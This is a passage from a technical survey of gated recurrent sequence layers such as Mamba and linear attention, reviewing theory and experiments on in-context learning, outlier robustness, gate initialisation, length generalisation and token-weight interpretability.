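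Test outliers can differ from those in training. Their direction may be a linear combination of the training outliers, with coefficients that have a positive sum, plus a component orthogonal to all known patterns. Their strength must be at least that of the training outliers and below an upper limit. Their labels may follow any rule.

The positive sum matters because training makes $w$ negative along the directions of the training outliers. An outlier in an entirely new direction doesn't lower $s_i$, so the gate treats it like a clean example. One pointing directly opposite to a training outlier would do more damage, since $s_i$ would be close to 1 and the layer would erase nearly everything before it.

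Robustness also requires more training. The bound on the number of training steps is larger for Mamba than for linear attention by a factor proportional to $l_{\text{train}}$. Much of this difference may come from the scale of the layers' outputs, because linear attention adds $l_{\text{train}}$ examples at full weight while Mamba's weights sum to less than 1. Mamba can also need larger batches, and its theorem requires outliers strong enough for the gate to learn and training prompts below a maximum length.

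### The experiments with outliers

Li and colleagues first trained one-layer models on synthetic prompts with 20 examples, 60% of them outliers. At test time, the outliers were new combinations of the three training patterns, with coefficients that summed to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Mamba's error stayed below 1% until the outlier fraction was close to 0.8, well beyond the guaranteed 0.6. Linear attention had large errors once the fraction exceeded 0.5. The results were similar whether the outliers' labels were flipped, all the same or random.

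In three-layer models, accuracy depended strongly on the position of the outliers. The accuracies below are for synthetic prompts in which half the examples were outliers.

| Position of outliers | Mamba | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the query | 99.73% | 93.68% | 99.40% |
| Random | 99.67% | 94.12% | 99.26% |
| Closest to the query | 82.73% | 93.96% | 99.28% |

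Li and colleagues explain Mamba's drop by the distance between the query and the clean examples. This doesn't quite follow from their theorem, in which only clean examples count towards the distance. A more likely reason is that the trained gate suppresses outliers imperfectly. With ten clean examples of write strength $s=0.5$ and ten outliers of $s=0.1$, the clean examples have 99.9% of the total weight if they come last, but only 35% if the outliers do.

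Training can reduce this weakness. When the researchers placed all outliers next to the query during the second half of training, accuracy for that position rose to 95.45%, and accuracy for the other two positions stayed at about 98%.

Softmax attention was almost as accurate as Mamba in the first two positions and much more accurate in the third, so a recurrent gate isn't the only way to resist outliers. The limit of 1/2 also doesn't apply in the same way to deeper linear attention. With outliers placed farthest from the query, the three-layer linear transformer reached 89.68% accuracy with 60% outliers and 69.10% with 80% outliers.

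Mamba's advantage over linear attention was smaller on real text. Li and colleagues built prompts of eight examples from the SST-2 film review dataset and inserted "James Bond" as the outlier, with an outlier fraction of 0.25 in training and 0.75 in testing. Mamba reached 74.10% and linear attention 70.18% with the outliers farthest away, 73.86% and 69.98% with them at random positions, and 71.95% and 69.82% with them closest. The test fraction of 0.75 is outside the theorem's guarantee, which covers fractions only up to 0.25 when training and test prompts both have eight examples.

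The paper also sketches an extension to Mamba-2, RetNet and GLA, but its version of Mamba-2 leaves out the write factor. Without that factor, the ordering constraint prevents any outlier from weighing less than an older clean example, so the suppression result can't carry over to that version unchanged. The write factor in the actual Mamba-2 layer could restore the result.

### A gate that learns to filter features

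Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, also train the gate, but to classify whole sequences rather than to learn from examples in a prompt. Each token is a noisy copy of one feature. Two features matter for the label and the rest are filler. In one kind of data, the more frequent of the two features determines the label. Training then raises $w$ along both and leaves it near zero along the filler, so the layer writes relevant tokens more strongly. The bound on training steps scales with the inverse square of the difference between the two features' frequencies. In the other kind of data, each relevant feature occurs twice and the label depends on which pair is closer together. Training then leaves $w$ near zero along the relevant features and makes it strongly negative along the filler, so the layer keeps its state across the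 filler between relevant tokens. In these experiments, an ungated model failed on the second kind of data. A five-block Mamba-2 model showed the same filtering, and its gate vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the relevant features and 0.00 with the filler.

The three analyses make different parts of the problem tractable.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Shandirasegaran and colleagues |
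|---|---|---|---|
| Task | regression in context | classification in context, with outliers | classification of whole sequences |
| Gate | fixed, independent of the token | trained | trained |
| Read and write matrices | trained from random values | trained from multiples of the identity | frozen at the identity |
| Inputs | Gaussian | sums of orthogonal patterns | orthogonal features plus small noise |
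| Training data | expected loss over all prompts | a fresh batch at each step | one finite dataset |

None of them trains both the gate and randomly initialised read and write matrices, and none covers a trained gate on in-context regression. So for regression prompts with several tasks, the evidence that training finds the best reachable weights is still experimental and comes mainly from the best-of-ten runs in *Gating is Weighting*.

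## How the initial strength of the gate decides between memorising and reading the context

In the regression tasks so far, every prompt had a new $\beta$, so a model could succeed only by reading the examples. In ordinary text, much of what a prompt states is also true outside that prompt, so a model can often answer from its parameters. Tong and colleagues find that whether a gated layer learns to memorise or to read the context depends on how fast its state decays at the start of training.

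### A task that memorisation almost solves

The task has $P$ items, each a fixed random vector $x_i$ with a fixed label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A prompt lists some of the items with their labels, but each label flips with probability $\epsilon$, independently in every prompt. The query repeats one listed item, and the correct answer is its label in that prompt. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a model that memorises the labels $y_i$ is right 90% of the time, and a model must read the labels in the prompt to be right every time.

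The model is a single layer with the same gate $g$ at every token. It uses the whole token as key, query and value, and adds the query token to its output. Training adjusts only the gate and a linear readout. The readout consists of a vector $w$ for the item and a number $v$ for the label, both starting at zero.

Suppose the item vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. Then only the listed copy of the query item matches the query, and it reaches the output multiplied by the cumulative gate $\alpha = g^\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is its distance from the query in tokens. With $\tilde y$ for the label in the prompt, the output is

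$$f = (1+\alpha)\,w^\top x + \alpha v\,\tilde y.$$

Multiplying by $\tilde y$ gives the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct:

$$z = \pm(1+\alpha)\,u + \alpha v, \qquad u = y\,w^\top x.$$

The sign is negative when the label is flipped. The $u$ term is the memorisation margin, which helps on the usual labels and hurts on flipped ones. The $v$ term is the retrieval margin, which helps on both.

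Training with the logistic loss makes the two margins grow at these initial rates:

$$\text{memorisation: } \frac{(1+\alpha)^2(1-2\epsilon)}{2P}, \qquad \text{retrieval: } \frac{\alpha^2}{2}.$$

Memorisation is slower with more items because $w$ has to learn each one separately, and each is the query in only one prompt out of $P$. All prompts train the same $v$. But the label reaches the readout at strength $\alpha$, so $v$ learns at a rate proportional to $\alpha$, and the margin multiplies it by $\alpha$ again. The ratio of retrieval to memorisation is

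$$\frac{P\alpha^2}{(1-2\epsilon)(1+\alpha)^2},$$

which for small $\alpha$ passes 1 at about

$$\alpha^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-2\epsilon}{P}}.$$

With $P=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, $\alpha^*$ is about 0.09. For retrieval to grow faster, the gate at each token must exceed about 0.79 if the item is 10 tokens away and 0.976 if it is 100 tokens away. (Keeping the factor $(1+\alpha)^2$ gives a threshold of 0.098, which barely changes these gates.)

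### How long the model stays on the plateau

A layer that starts well below the threshold memorises first. Its memorisation margin settles at $\log((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon)$, or 2.2 for $\epsilon=0.1$, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the usual label. Meanwhile $v$ keeps growing at a rate proportional to $\alpha$. Once $v$ reaches about $1/\log(1/\alpha_0)$, where $\alpha_0$ is the initial cumulative gate, training also starts to weaken the decay noticeably, and retrieval then takes over comparatively quickly. The time until the retrieval margin overtakes the memorisation margin is therefore of order

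$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0\log(1/\alpha_0)}.$$

The proof assumes that the model has finished memorising before retrieval begins, and it drops some small terms. In the simple model, measured escape times followed the formula closely.

Since $\alpha_0$ shrinks exponentially with distance, the plateau can outlast any realistic training run. With a gate of 0.8, moving the item from 20 to 50 tokens before the query makes the escape time more than 300 times longer.

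### Long contexts need some decay

If weak decay always helped, a designer could simply remove the gate. Tong and colleagues show why this fails in long prompts. They now draw new Gaussian items and random labels for every prompt, so the model can't memorise anything, and they hold the gate fixed. In $d$ dimensions, random items are only roughly orthogonal, and each of the other items, the distractors, adds a little noise to the retrieved label. For a query of length 1, the probability of error is

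$$\Phi\!\left(-g^\Delta\sqrt{\frac{d}{\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} g^{2j} - g^{2\Delta}}}\,\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of listed items and $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function.

Without decay, the square root becomes $\sqrt{d/(\ell-1)}$. With $d=128$, the error is 16% with 128 distractors, 36% with 1,023 and 46% with 12,800, and it approaches 50% as the prompt grows.

Decay limits the noise. Let $\tau = -1/\log g$ be the time constant, the number of tokens after which a contribution falls to 37%. The sum of $g^{2j}$ then stays near $\tau/2$ for any long prompt, but the item itself also fades. As long as $\tau$ is much smaller than $d$, the farthest item that the layer can retrieve at a given error rate lies at a distance of order

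$$\tau\log(d/\tau).$$

With $d=128$ and $\tau=16$, which corresponds to a gate of about 0.94, the error is 6% at distance 16, 29% at distance 32 and 47% at distance 64, however long the prompt is. A slower gate (larger $\tau$) extends the reach only up to a point. For $d=128$ and a maximum error of 10%, the best $\tau$ is about 58, which reaches only 29 tokens back.

### Key–value lists and logical rules

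Tong and colleagues tested these predictions on full Mamba-2 models. In the first test, a 24-layer model read up to 512 key–value pairs and had to give the values for the first tenth of the keys. Each key and each value was eight tokens long. The pairs came from a fixed dictionary, but each value token was changed with probability 0.1, so a model that only recited the dictionary would get a whole value right with probability $0.9^8 = 0.43$.

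With Mamba-2's default initialisation, the model stayed at this baseline for all 100,000 steps. With weaker initial decay, it learned to read the list, and the weaker the decay, the sooner it learned.

This failure is unsurprising given the default values. Mamba-2 draws $|A|$ between 1 and 16. With initial steps between 0.001 and 0.1, as in Mamba, a head in the middle of both ranges has a time constant of about 12 tokens, and the slowest possible head has a time constant of 1,000 tokens. In a full list, the first keys are more than 7,000 tokens from the query, so even the slowest head's cumulative gate over that distance is below 0.001 at initialisation.

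The measured escape time grew roughly in proportion to the initial decay rate. Tong and colleagues present this as plausible support for their formula, but they treat $\alpha$ as inversely proportional to the decay rate. By their own definition, $\alpha$ falls exponentially with the decay rate, so for small $\alpha$ the formula predicts a much steeper rise in escape time. The experiment confirms that stronger decay delays retrieval, but not that the delay grows as steeply as the formula predicts.

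In the second test, a four-layer model received a starting fact, a goal and a list of rules of the form "if A, then B", known as Horn clauses. It had to name a rule that led towards the goal. Most rule names stayed the same throughout training, but some changed from prompt to prompt. To separate memory from reading, the researchers either removed the correct rule from the list, so the model could name it only from memory, or renamed the rule, so the model had to read the new name from the prompt. Models with stronger initial decay relied on memorised names for longer, and those with very weak initial decay never fully memorised them.

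Both tasks also had a version that tested length generalisation, with the relevant pairs or rules close to the query. Models with stronger decay did better on these versions. The key–value models were trained on up to 512 pairs and tested on up to 2,048, while the rule models were trained on up to 8 rules and tested on up to 128. On the rule task, models with weak decay became less accurate as the list grew, while those with strong decay stayed accurate far beyond the training length.

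### The tool-calling test

A third test used Mamba-2 models with 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on 300 billion tokens. Before fine-tuning them to call software tools, Tong and colleagues multiplied every decay rate by a constant. This changes $A$ but not the step size, so it changes the gate without changing the write strength. For example, halving the rate turns a gate of 0.90 into 0.95.

The models then chose from lists of tools in an extended version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. Models with weaker decay were moderately more accurate and less often called a tool that wasn't on the list. Some did better on this task with weaker decay than their gates had learned in pretraining.

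Gate strength had no visible effect on length generalisation, contrary to the synthetic results. The models were trained on lists of up to 24 tools, and all the Mamba models held up better than a transformer on longer lists. The order of the tools may explain part of the mismatch. In this test the most relevant tool came first, far from the query, while the theory predicts that strong decay helps only when the relevant item is close.

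In another experiment, the search step that supplied the tools was unreliable, so a longer list was more likely to include the right tool. Mamba models with moderate decay kept or improved their accuracy as the list grew, while models with weak decay lost accuracy. The tool tests therefore support weaker decay for retrieval at familiar lengths, but they don't establish how much decay a model needs for longer lists.

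### Trained gates stay close to their initial values

The gate's starting value matters partly because training cannot easily correct it. Tong and colleagues find that the gate's gradient contains the factor $(\alpha\log\alpha)^2$. This factor peaks at 0.135 when $\alpha$ is 0.37, but is only 0.00005 when $\alpha$ is 0.001 and vanishes as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Training therefore barely corrects a gate that starts with very strong or very weak decay.

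In the rule task, the median time constants started between 0.2 and 21,000 tokens. After 200,000 training steps they still ranked in the same order, and most had barely changed, though the largest fell from 21,000 to 12,000.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DAMI*, found the same persistence in Gated DeltaNet language models. Initial and trained gate parameters had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.99 under three initialisations. Heads that start with slow decay therefore mostly remain the slow ones, although training could still shift all heads together.

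### Weak decay helps even without a memorisation shortcut

Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* that Mamba learns to copy random strings much faster if it starts with almost no decay. A model can't memorise random strings in advance, so competition from memorisation can't explain this result. The other half of the theory still applies, because a label or token that arrives at strength $\alpha$ produces a correspondingly weak training signal.

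"Mimetic" initialisation sets the decay rate near zero and the step size near 1, so that a Mamba layer initially approximates linear attention. It also makes keys and queries similar at the start and, in Mamba-2, sets the short convolution to pass each token through unchanged at first. Only the change to the decay had a large effect in the original Mamba, but the other changes also helped in Mamba-2.

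With this initialization, a Mamba-2 with a state dimension of 32 copied about as well as a default-initialized one with a dimension of 512. Some layers of a pretrained Mamba also had cumulative gates close to 1 throughout, and their weights were a good starting point for learning to copy. So large-scale pretraining can produce such layers by itself.

Weak decay also improved copying accuracy on strings twice as long as those in training, which it did not do in the length tests of Tong and colleagues. This is probably because the needed token is in a different place. In copying, it is always a whole string back, so stronger decay does more damage as the string grows. In Tong and colleagues' tests, it was close to the query, and the extra tokens were mostly distractors.

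*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) likewise found that gated layers learned to recall key–value pairs more slowly than layers without decay, but gradually approached the same accuracy. This suggests that the gate mainly slows learning in such tasks, although any fixed-size state also has limited capacity.

### Recency and over-smoothing

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off without mentioning memorisation. They prove that a token's influence on a later output decays at least exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the largest gate value in the layer. This holds even when the gates depend on the token, as long as they stay below 1.

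The bias shows up in image classification when the model takes an image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels and predicts its class after the last one. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. A transformer lost more accuracy from noise in the first 32 pixels than from noise in the last 32.

Gates near 1 have the opposite problem, which Wang and colleagues call over-smoothing. Over a sequence of length $T$, the difference between any two states is at most

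$$1 - g_{\min}^{\,T-1}$$

times the largest difference between two inputs, where $g_{\min}$ is the smallest gate value. With $T=100$ and $g_{\min}=0.999$ this factor is 0.09, so all states look much alike. The theorem assumes that the gate and the write strength add up to at most 1, which forces a layer with a gate near 1 to write very weakly. The mimetic initialisation keeps the write strength near 1 as well, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

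Their remedy, polarisation, fixes the gate at 1 for one state coordinate and at 0 for another, and lets training set the other gates. The table shows how accurately Mamba models recall values from lists of key–value pairs.

| Coordinates with a fixed gate | Layers | Average over 64, 128 and 256 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 72.1% | 36.0% |
| none | 4 | 71.6% | 33.5% |
| one at 1 | 2 | 83.6% | 56.4% |
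| one at 0 | 4 | 81.4% | 52.2% |
| one at 1, one at 0 | 4 | 93.4% | 81.6% |

Adding layers helped only after the gates became more varied. This favours a mixture of slow and fast coordinates over a single compromise value.

### Extending a trained model to longer texts

Several methods try to repair length generalisation after training, but they assume different causes of the failure. In *DeciMamba*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024) attribute it to excessive forgetting. Beyond the training length, the cumulative gate is a product of so many factors that the contributions of early tokens almost vanish, even if each factor is close to 1. With $A=-1$, for example, 10,000 filler tokens with a step of 0.001 each reduce an earlier token's contribution to $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%, of its original size.

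DeciMamba keeps the decay parameter unchanged but drops the tokens with the smallest step sizes in the layers that use the most distant context, so fewer gates are multiplied together. Ben-Kish and colleagues trained small models to find the relevant document among 11. With 60 documents, accuracy was 65.3% with DeciMamba and 45.3% without it. With 100 documents, it was 37.0% and 5.7%, respectively.

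In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) rescale $A$ itself, using one factor per layer, which they fit on 20 sample texts. They argue that some parts of the state grow too large in long texts while others vanish. In a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, the largest state norm rose from 159 at 1,000 tokens to 1,243 at 64,000, while the smallest fell from 0.0033 to 0.0002. The next table gives this model's perplexity on books.

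| Method | 2K tokens | 16K tokens | 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.52 | 115.65 | 1,479.45 |
| Rescaled step sizes | 4.34 | 5.00 | 27.50 |
| Rescaled $A$ | 4.38 | 3.28 | 4.72 |

Rescaling also halves perplexity at 2,000 tokens, the length used in training, so length can't account for the whole gain. In the original Mamba, rescaling the step sizes often worked better up to 16,000 tokens.

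Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, reach almost the opposite diagnosis from DeciMamba's. They compared a model's predictions with and without the earliest part of a long text, and found that failing models depended too much on the earliest tokens. Their explanation is that long texts produce states that never occurred in training, where every sequence started from an empty state.

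Their fix changes the initial state, not the gate formula. During a short extra phase of training, each sequence usually starts from the final state of another one. After 500 steps of this, about 0.1% of the pretraining budget, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens worked on sequences of 128,000. The model then had larger state norms than the original at almost all positions, which is evidence against large states themselves being the problem. In the 2026 study *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, Mamba adapted to the lengths it had seen in training and did not learn a method that works at any length, which also suggests that the training distribution is responsible.

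### Choosing an initial gate

For a general language model, the best-supported choice is a wide range of time constants across heads. Feng and colleagues space them geometrically from 1 token to 4,096, the training length. With 16 heads, each time constant is about 1.74 times the one before. They also make the gates in the middle layers respond more strongly to the current token than those in the early and late layers do.

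They tested this on five architectures with about 100 million parameters each. Average accuracy in finding a planted sentence or number in a long text rose by 5 to 17 percentage points, including a rise from 10.0% to 24.4% for Mamba-2. But performance on language modelling and on retrieval from real documents of 2,000 tokens stayed about the same, so the evidence for a practical benefit comes from synthetic tests on small models.

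The time constant $1/(|A|\Delta_t)$ needs spreading, not just $A$. When Feng and colleagues spaced only the decay rates geometrically and kept the default step sizes, Mamba-2 gained less than 4 points. The rates apparently ran from 1 to 4,096, which with a step of 0.01 gives time constants of only 0.02 to 100 tokens. A quick check is to compute the cumulative gate at the longest distance that matters. To keep a tenth of a contribution after 4,000 tokens, a head needs a time constant of at least 1,740 tokens.

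Some anecdotal evidence also supports a mixture of initial gate strengths. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports losing two training runs of a small test model before spreading the initial gates between about 0.78 and 0.999, which correspond to memory lengths of 4 to 1,000 tokens.

A small model that only has to copy or retrieve at lengths close to those in training does better if its gate starts with almost no decay. Two groups independently found this, and the effects were large. If the same model must also handle much longer lists with the relevant item near the end, it needs some heads that decay faster. Tong and colleagues themselves doubt that a new initialisation, or removing the gate, is a general solution.

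An easy experiment with a pretrained Mamba-2 is to multiply $A$ by a constant below 1 before fine-tuning and compare a few values, though the direct evidence for this comes from one model size and one kind of task. If the model then has trouble with long inputs, the extra training phase with non-empty initial states is worth trying before stronger decay. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested that phase on models with ordinary gates, so it may work less well after $A$ has been rescaled.

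Changing the training data can improve recall without changing the gate. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens in a sample of web text completed a rare word pair that had already occurred in the same context, so ordinary text provides little training signal for retrieval. Recall improved when they repeated sentences within the context and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context, even when they did this only in the last fifth of training. General language modelling became slightly worse.

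## How to measure the token weights of a trained model

A head's decay rate limits how far back it can use tokens, but which tokens it uses depends on the prompt. We can measure how much it uses each token because the unrolled sum gives the exact coefficient of every past value in the head's output.

For a Mamba-2 head, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record the key $B_i$, query $C_i$, value $x_i$ and step size $\Delta_i$ at every token. Take the keys, queries and values after the short convolution and its activation, since that is the form in which they enter the recurrence.
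2. Compute the cumulative gates from running sums of the log gates $A\Delta_i$.
3. Multiply each cumulative gate by the earlier token's write strength and by its match with the current query:

$$M_{ti} = e^{A(\Delta_{i+1}+\cdots+\Delta_t)}\;\Delta_i\;(B_i^\top C_t), \qquad i \le t.$$

Row $t$ of the resulting lower-triangular matrix holds the coefficients of the values that contribute to the output at token $t$. Multiplying the matrix by the recorded values should reproduce the recurrence's output before the skip connection, up to rounding error. This check catches index errors and missing write strengths, which still produce plausible-looking matrices.

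### Keep the gate and the match apart

The next table extends the five-token example with some invented matches and a write strength of 1.

| Token | Cumulative gate | Match with the query | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.80 | −1.0 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Token 1 has the smallest cumulative gate and the second-largest product in magnitude. Tokens 3 and 4 have equal cumulative gates, but their products differ by a factor of ten.

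It's best to report the cumulative gate, the write strength, the query-key match and their product separately. The theorems about ordering, delimiters and outliers concern the cumulative gate and, where there is one, the write strength. A heatmap of the product alone can't show whether a model weights its examples as the theory predicts, because the match would make the rows uneven even if every gate were 1.

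A token in Mamba or GLA has no single cumulative gate. To measure the effect of the gates, one can compute each row of token weights twice, once with the recorded gates and once with all gates set to 1, and compare the two.

### Hidden attention matrices

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, computed these matrices for the original Mamba. The smallest Vision Mamba, a version for images, has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix, while a comparable vision transformer has 3 attention heads per layer. The channels in a layer share $B$ and $C$, so their matrices differ only through the step sizes and $A$.

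Ali and colleagues averaged over the channels to get one map per layer. This loses information because entries can be negative without a softmax, so a positive entry in one channel can cancel a negative one in another. They took absolute values for their plots, so token 3 in the table above would appear as the most important token, with no indication that its weight is negative.

The model reads its answer from the classification token, and in the averaged maps for images, the patches closest to that token had the most influence. Decaying gates would produce this pattern, but each entry in a map is the product of the gates and a match, so the map alone can't show how much each contributed.

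In a perturbation test of the maps, the researchers blacked out the pixels that a map ranked highest and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell, then repeated the test starting with the lowest-ranked pixels. They also compared the maps with the true outlines of the objects. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024), by the same three researchers, later extended the matrix to the rest of the block. The results below are for both versions on small ImageNet vision models, using maps that also include a gradient for the predicted class.

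| Test | Recurrence only | Whole Mamba layer | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Average accuracy, least relevant pixels removed first (higher is better) | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |
| Overlap with the true outline (higher is better) | 54.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

The first two columns can be compared directly because they cover the same kind of model. The comparison with the transformer is less informative. Ali and colleagues warn that it doesn't show which architecture is easier to explain, and that Mamba may just be more sensitive to blacked-out patches.

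### Adding the convolution and the output gate

For one channel of a Mamba layer, the extended matrix is a product of four matrices:

$$H = D_{\text{out}}\, M\, D_{\text{act}}\, F.$$

The matrix $F$ applies the short convolution, $D_{\text{act}}$ its activation, $M$ the recurrence and $D_{\text{out}}$ the output gate. Mamba-2 needs one more diagonal matrix for its normalisation. Wolf and colleagues derive similar matrix products for RWKV, RetNet and other gated layers, so the resulting maps can be compared across architectures.

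The activation is the difficult step. SiLU of $u$ equals $u$ times the sigmoid of $u$, so one can treat the sigmoid as a fixed multiplier and split $u$ among the tokens. Suppose two neighbouring tokens contribute 3 and −2 to a convolution output of 1. The activated output is 0.73, which splits into 2.19 and −1.46. These parts add up exactly, but each depends on both tokens because the multiplier does.

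In LATIM, their method for Mamba and Mamba-2, Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each token's part separately. In the same example, this gives 2.86 and −0.24, which add up to 2.62 instead of 0.73. Each part depends on only one token, but the sum is no longer exact. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the reported error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third.

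Wolf and colleagues tested how much these extra components matter by leaving them out of the formula one at a time, without changing the model. The overlap with true outlines fell from 62.5 to 50.6 without the convolution and to 55.8 without the output gate, but only to 62.4 without the activation. A map of the recurrence alone can therefore be quite misleading about the layer.

The gains on text were smaller. In tests on science questions with Mamba models of 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, the extended matrix improved one perturbation score by about 2% and another by at least 10%. (The table's caption reverses which direction is better for both scores, so this reading follows the tests' definitions.) The researchers also used the maps to choose words for AMPLIFY, a method that adds explanations to the examples in a prompt. This raised a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba's score on Snarks, a sarcasm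 test, from 48.8% to 60.0%, compared with 58.1% using the recurrence-only maps. The maps are useful for this purpose, but the improvement isn't evidence that they describe how the model learns from examples.

### Testing the weights where the right tokens are known

Copying and translation allow a more direct test, because we know which earlier tokens should matter. LATIM computes the vector that each earlier token contributes to the layer's output, after the output gate and the final projection. One version scores a token by the length of this vector. Unlike an entry of $M$, the score depends on the size of the token's value and on whether the output projection preserves it.

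Pitorro and Treviso trained models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A correct map should highlight the token being copied and its immediate neighbours. For Mamba-2, average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.49 with the recurrence-only matrices and 0.86 with LATIM. For the original Mamba, LATIM raised it only from 0.36 to 0.41.

They also fine-tuned models for translation and compared the maps with human word alignments between German and English, using alignment error rate (lower is better).

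| Model | Recurrence only | LATIM, vector length |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130M parameters | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Mamba, 370M | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Mamba-2, 130M | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Mamba-2, 370M | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Each entry is for that method's best-scoring layer, so an arbitrary layer will usually do worse. Combining all layers into one map also gave worse results. LATIM's combined version had error rates between 0.63 and 0.69 on these sentences. MambaLRP, which traces relevance backwards from the output, did better on the original Mamba, with error rates of 0.50 and 0.47.

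The maps may also explain some failures. When a pretrained Mamba-2 had to find one of several numbers hidden in a text, it didn't consistently focus on the right key, and it did worse when that key came first. When it had to count frequent words, its weight on repeated words decayed over time. Both observations fit the recency bias of the gates, but the scores combine gate and match, so they don't establish the cause.

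### A large weight may have no effect on the answer

Even an exact weight describes only one step of the model's computation, so a token with a large weight may still have little effect on the output. Its value vector can be tiny, its contribution can cancel against another token's, or later layers can make little use of it.

Weights are harder to interpret in deeper layers, because a "token" there may already contain information from many others. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes heads that condense a segment, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into a single token, from which later heads retrieve the answer. Both transformers and state-space language models have such heads, though the patterns are smoother in state-space models. If a later head puts a large weight on a summary token, its weights don't show which of the original words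 mattered.

The usual way to check the weights is to remove an example from the input or flip its label, then see whether the answer changes as much as expected from the weights. But this also changes the gates and keys at that position and, in deeper layers, at later positions, so the change in the answer includes more than the example's own contribution.

The matrix form allows a cleaner check, in which one halves one example's entries in the mask $L$, keeps all the layer's keys, queries and values fixed, and runs the rest of the model. The edited mask doesn't have to match any actual sequence of gates. Halving an irrelevant token's entries instead serves as a control. Another test replaces each gate with the head's average gate. If the answers stay the same, the model didn't need token-dependent gates for that prompt.

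### Do trained models learn functions as the theory predicts?

Behavioural tests are simpler and check whether the model's predictions are good. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares models of similar size trained from scratch on a range of in-context tasks. On linear regression in 20 dimensions, Mamba did about as well as a transformer. A Mamba block with a fixed S4 recurrence in place of the selective layer did almost as well, while plain S4 did much worse. This agrees with the theory, which predicts that the layer gains little from weighting independent examples from a single task differently.

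The results with outliers are harder to interpret. When 90% of the examples were copies of one meaningless pair, Mamba did better than the transformer, especially on test prompts without outliers. A gate or write strength that depends on the token could easily recognise such a pair. When half the examples were outliers that differed from each other, the transformer did better, even though a single token was enough to recognise these outliers too. Their labels filled all 20 coordinates, while ordinary labels filled only one. The prompts also differed in length, with 512 examples in one test and 101 in the other. We can't tell from either result whether the gate removed the outliers, because the prediction error depends on the whole model.

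Crediting the gate for a model's success on a task can be misleading, as sparse parity shows. Each input has ten coordinates of $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of two of them, which the model must identify from the examples. Mamba solved this with as few as two layers, while transformers stayed at chance even with 24 layers and a million training steps. But a version of Mamba with a fixed S4 recurrence did just as well, so token-dependent gates can't explain Mamba's success.

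Retrieval was Mamba's clearest weakness. Given 32 pairs of random key and value vectors and 16 queries, Mamba had a mean squared error of 0.15, compared with less than 0.000001 for a transformer with positional encoding. A hybrid of Mamba and attention layers did almost as well as the transformer.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, tested whether small trained models improve their answers from layer to layer. They applied the model's final readout after every layer and corrected the result with one scale and one offset per task. On linear regression, the logarithm of the error fell almost steadily through the layers in both Mamba and a transformer. Both models ended with lower errors than 24 steps of gradient descent, with or without preconditioning. On decision trees, the error stayed high for more than half of the layers.

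Steady improvement fits the theory's stacked gradient steps, but it also fits many other iterative methods. The results for longer prompts are more specific evidence. Models trained with 40 examples generally did worse when given more, and all three Mamba runs got much worse. With 160 examples, Mamba's best answer came from an intermediate layer, and the later layers made it worse. A layer with a fixed preconditioner would also be miscalibrated at a new prompt length, though Grazzi and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the decline.

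They also tested pretrained language models on 27 simple tasks, such as translating words and naming capitals, with five examples per prompt. Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters was about as accurate as transformers of similar or somewhat larger size, and nearly as accurate as LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. So by early 2024 it was clear that Mamba could learn in context on simple language tasks, but not how it did so.

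### Learning a small language from the prompt

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task between regression and ordinary text. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from a randomly generated language, whose rules determine which symbols may come next. Test prompts use new languages, so the model has to infer the rules from the strings. Transformers learned this from far fewer training examples than Mamba, GLA and other recurrent models. Except with very large training sets, most of the other models did worse than a simple program that counts which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the prompt's last few symbols.

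Park and colleagues repeated the test with longer training. After 120 passes through the data, Mamba's most likely next symbol was valid 87.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for a transformer. Hybrids of Mamba and attention layers reached 99.8% after only 15 passes.

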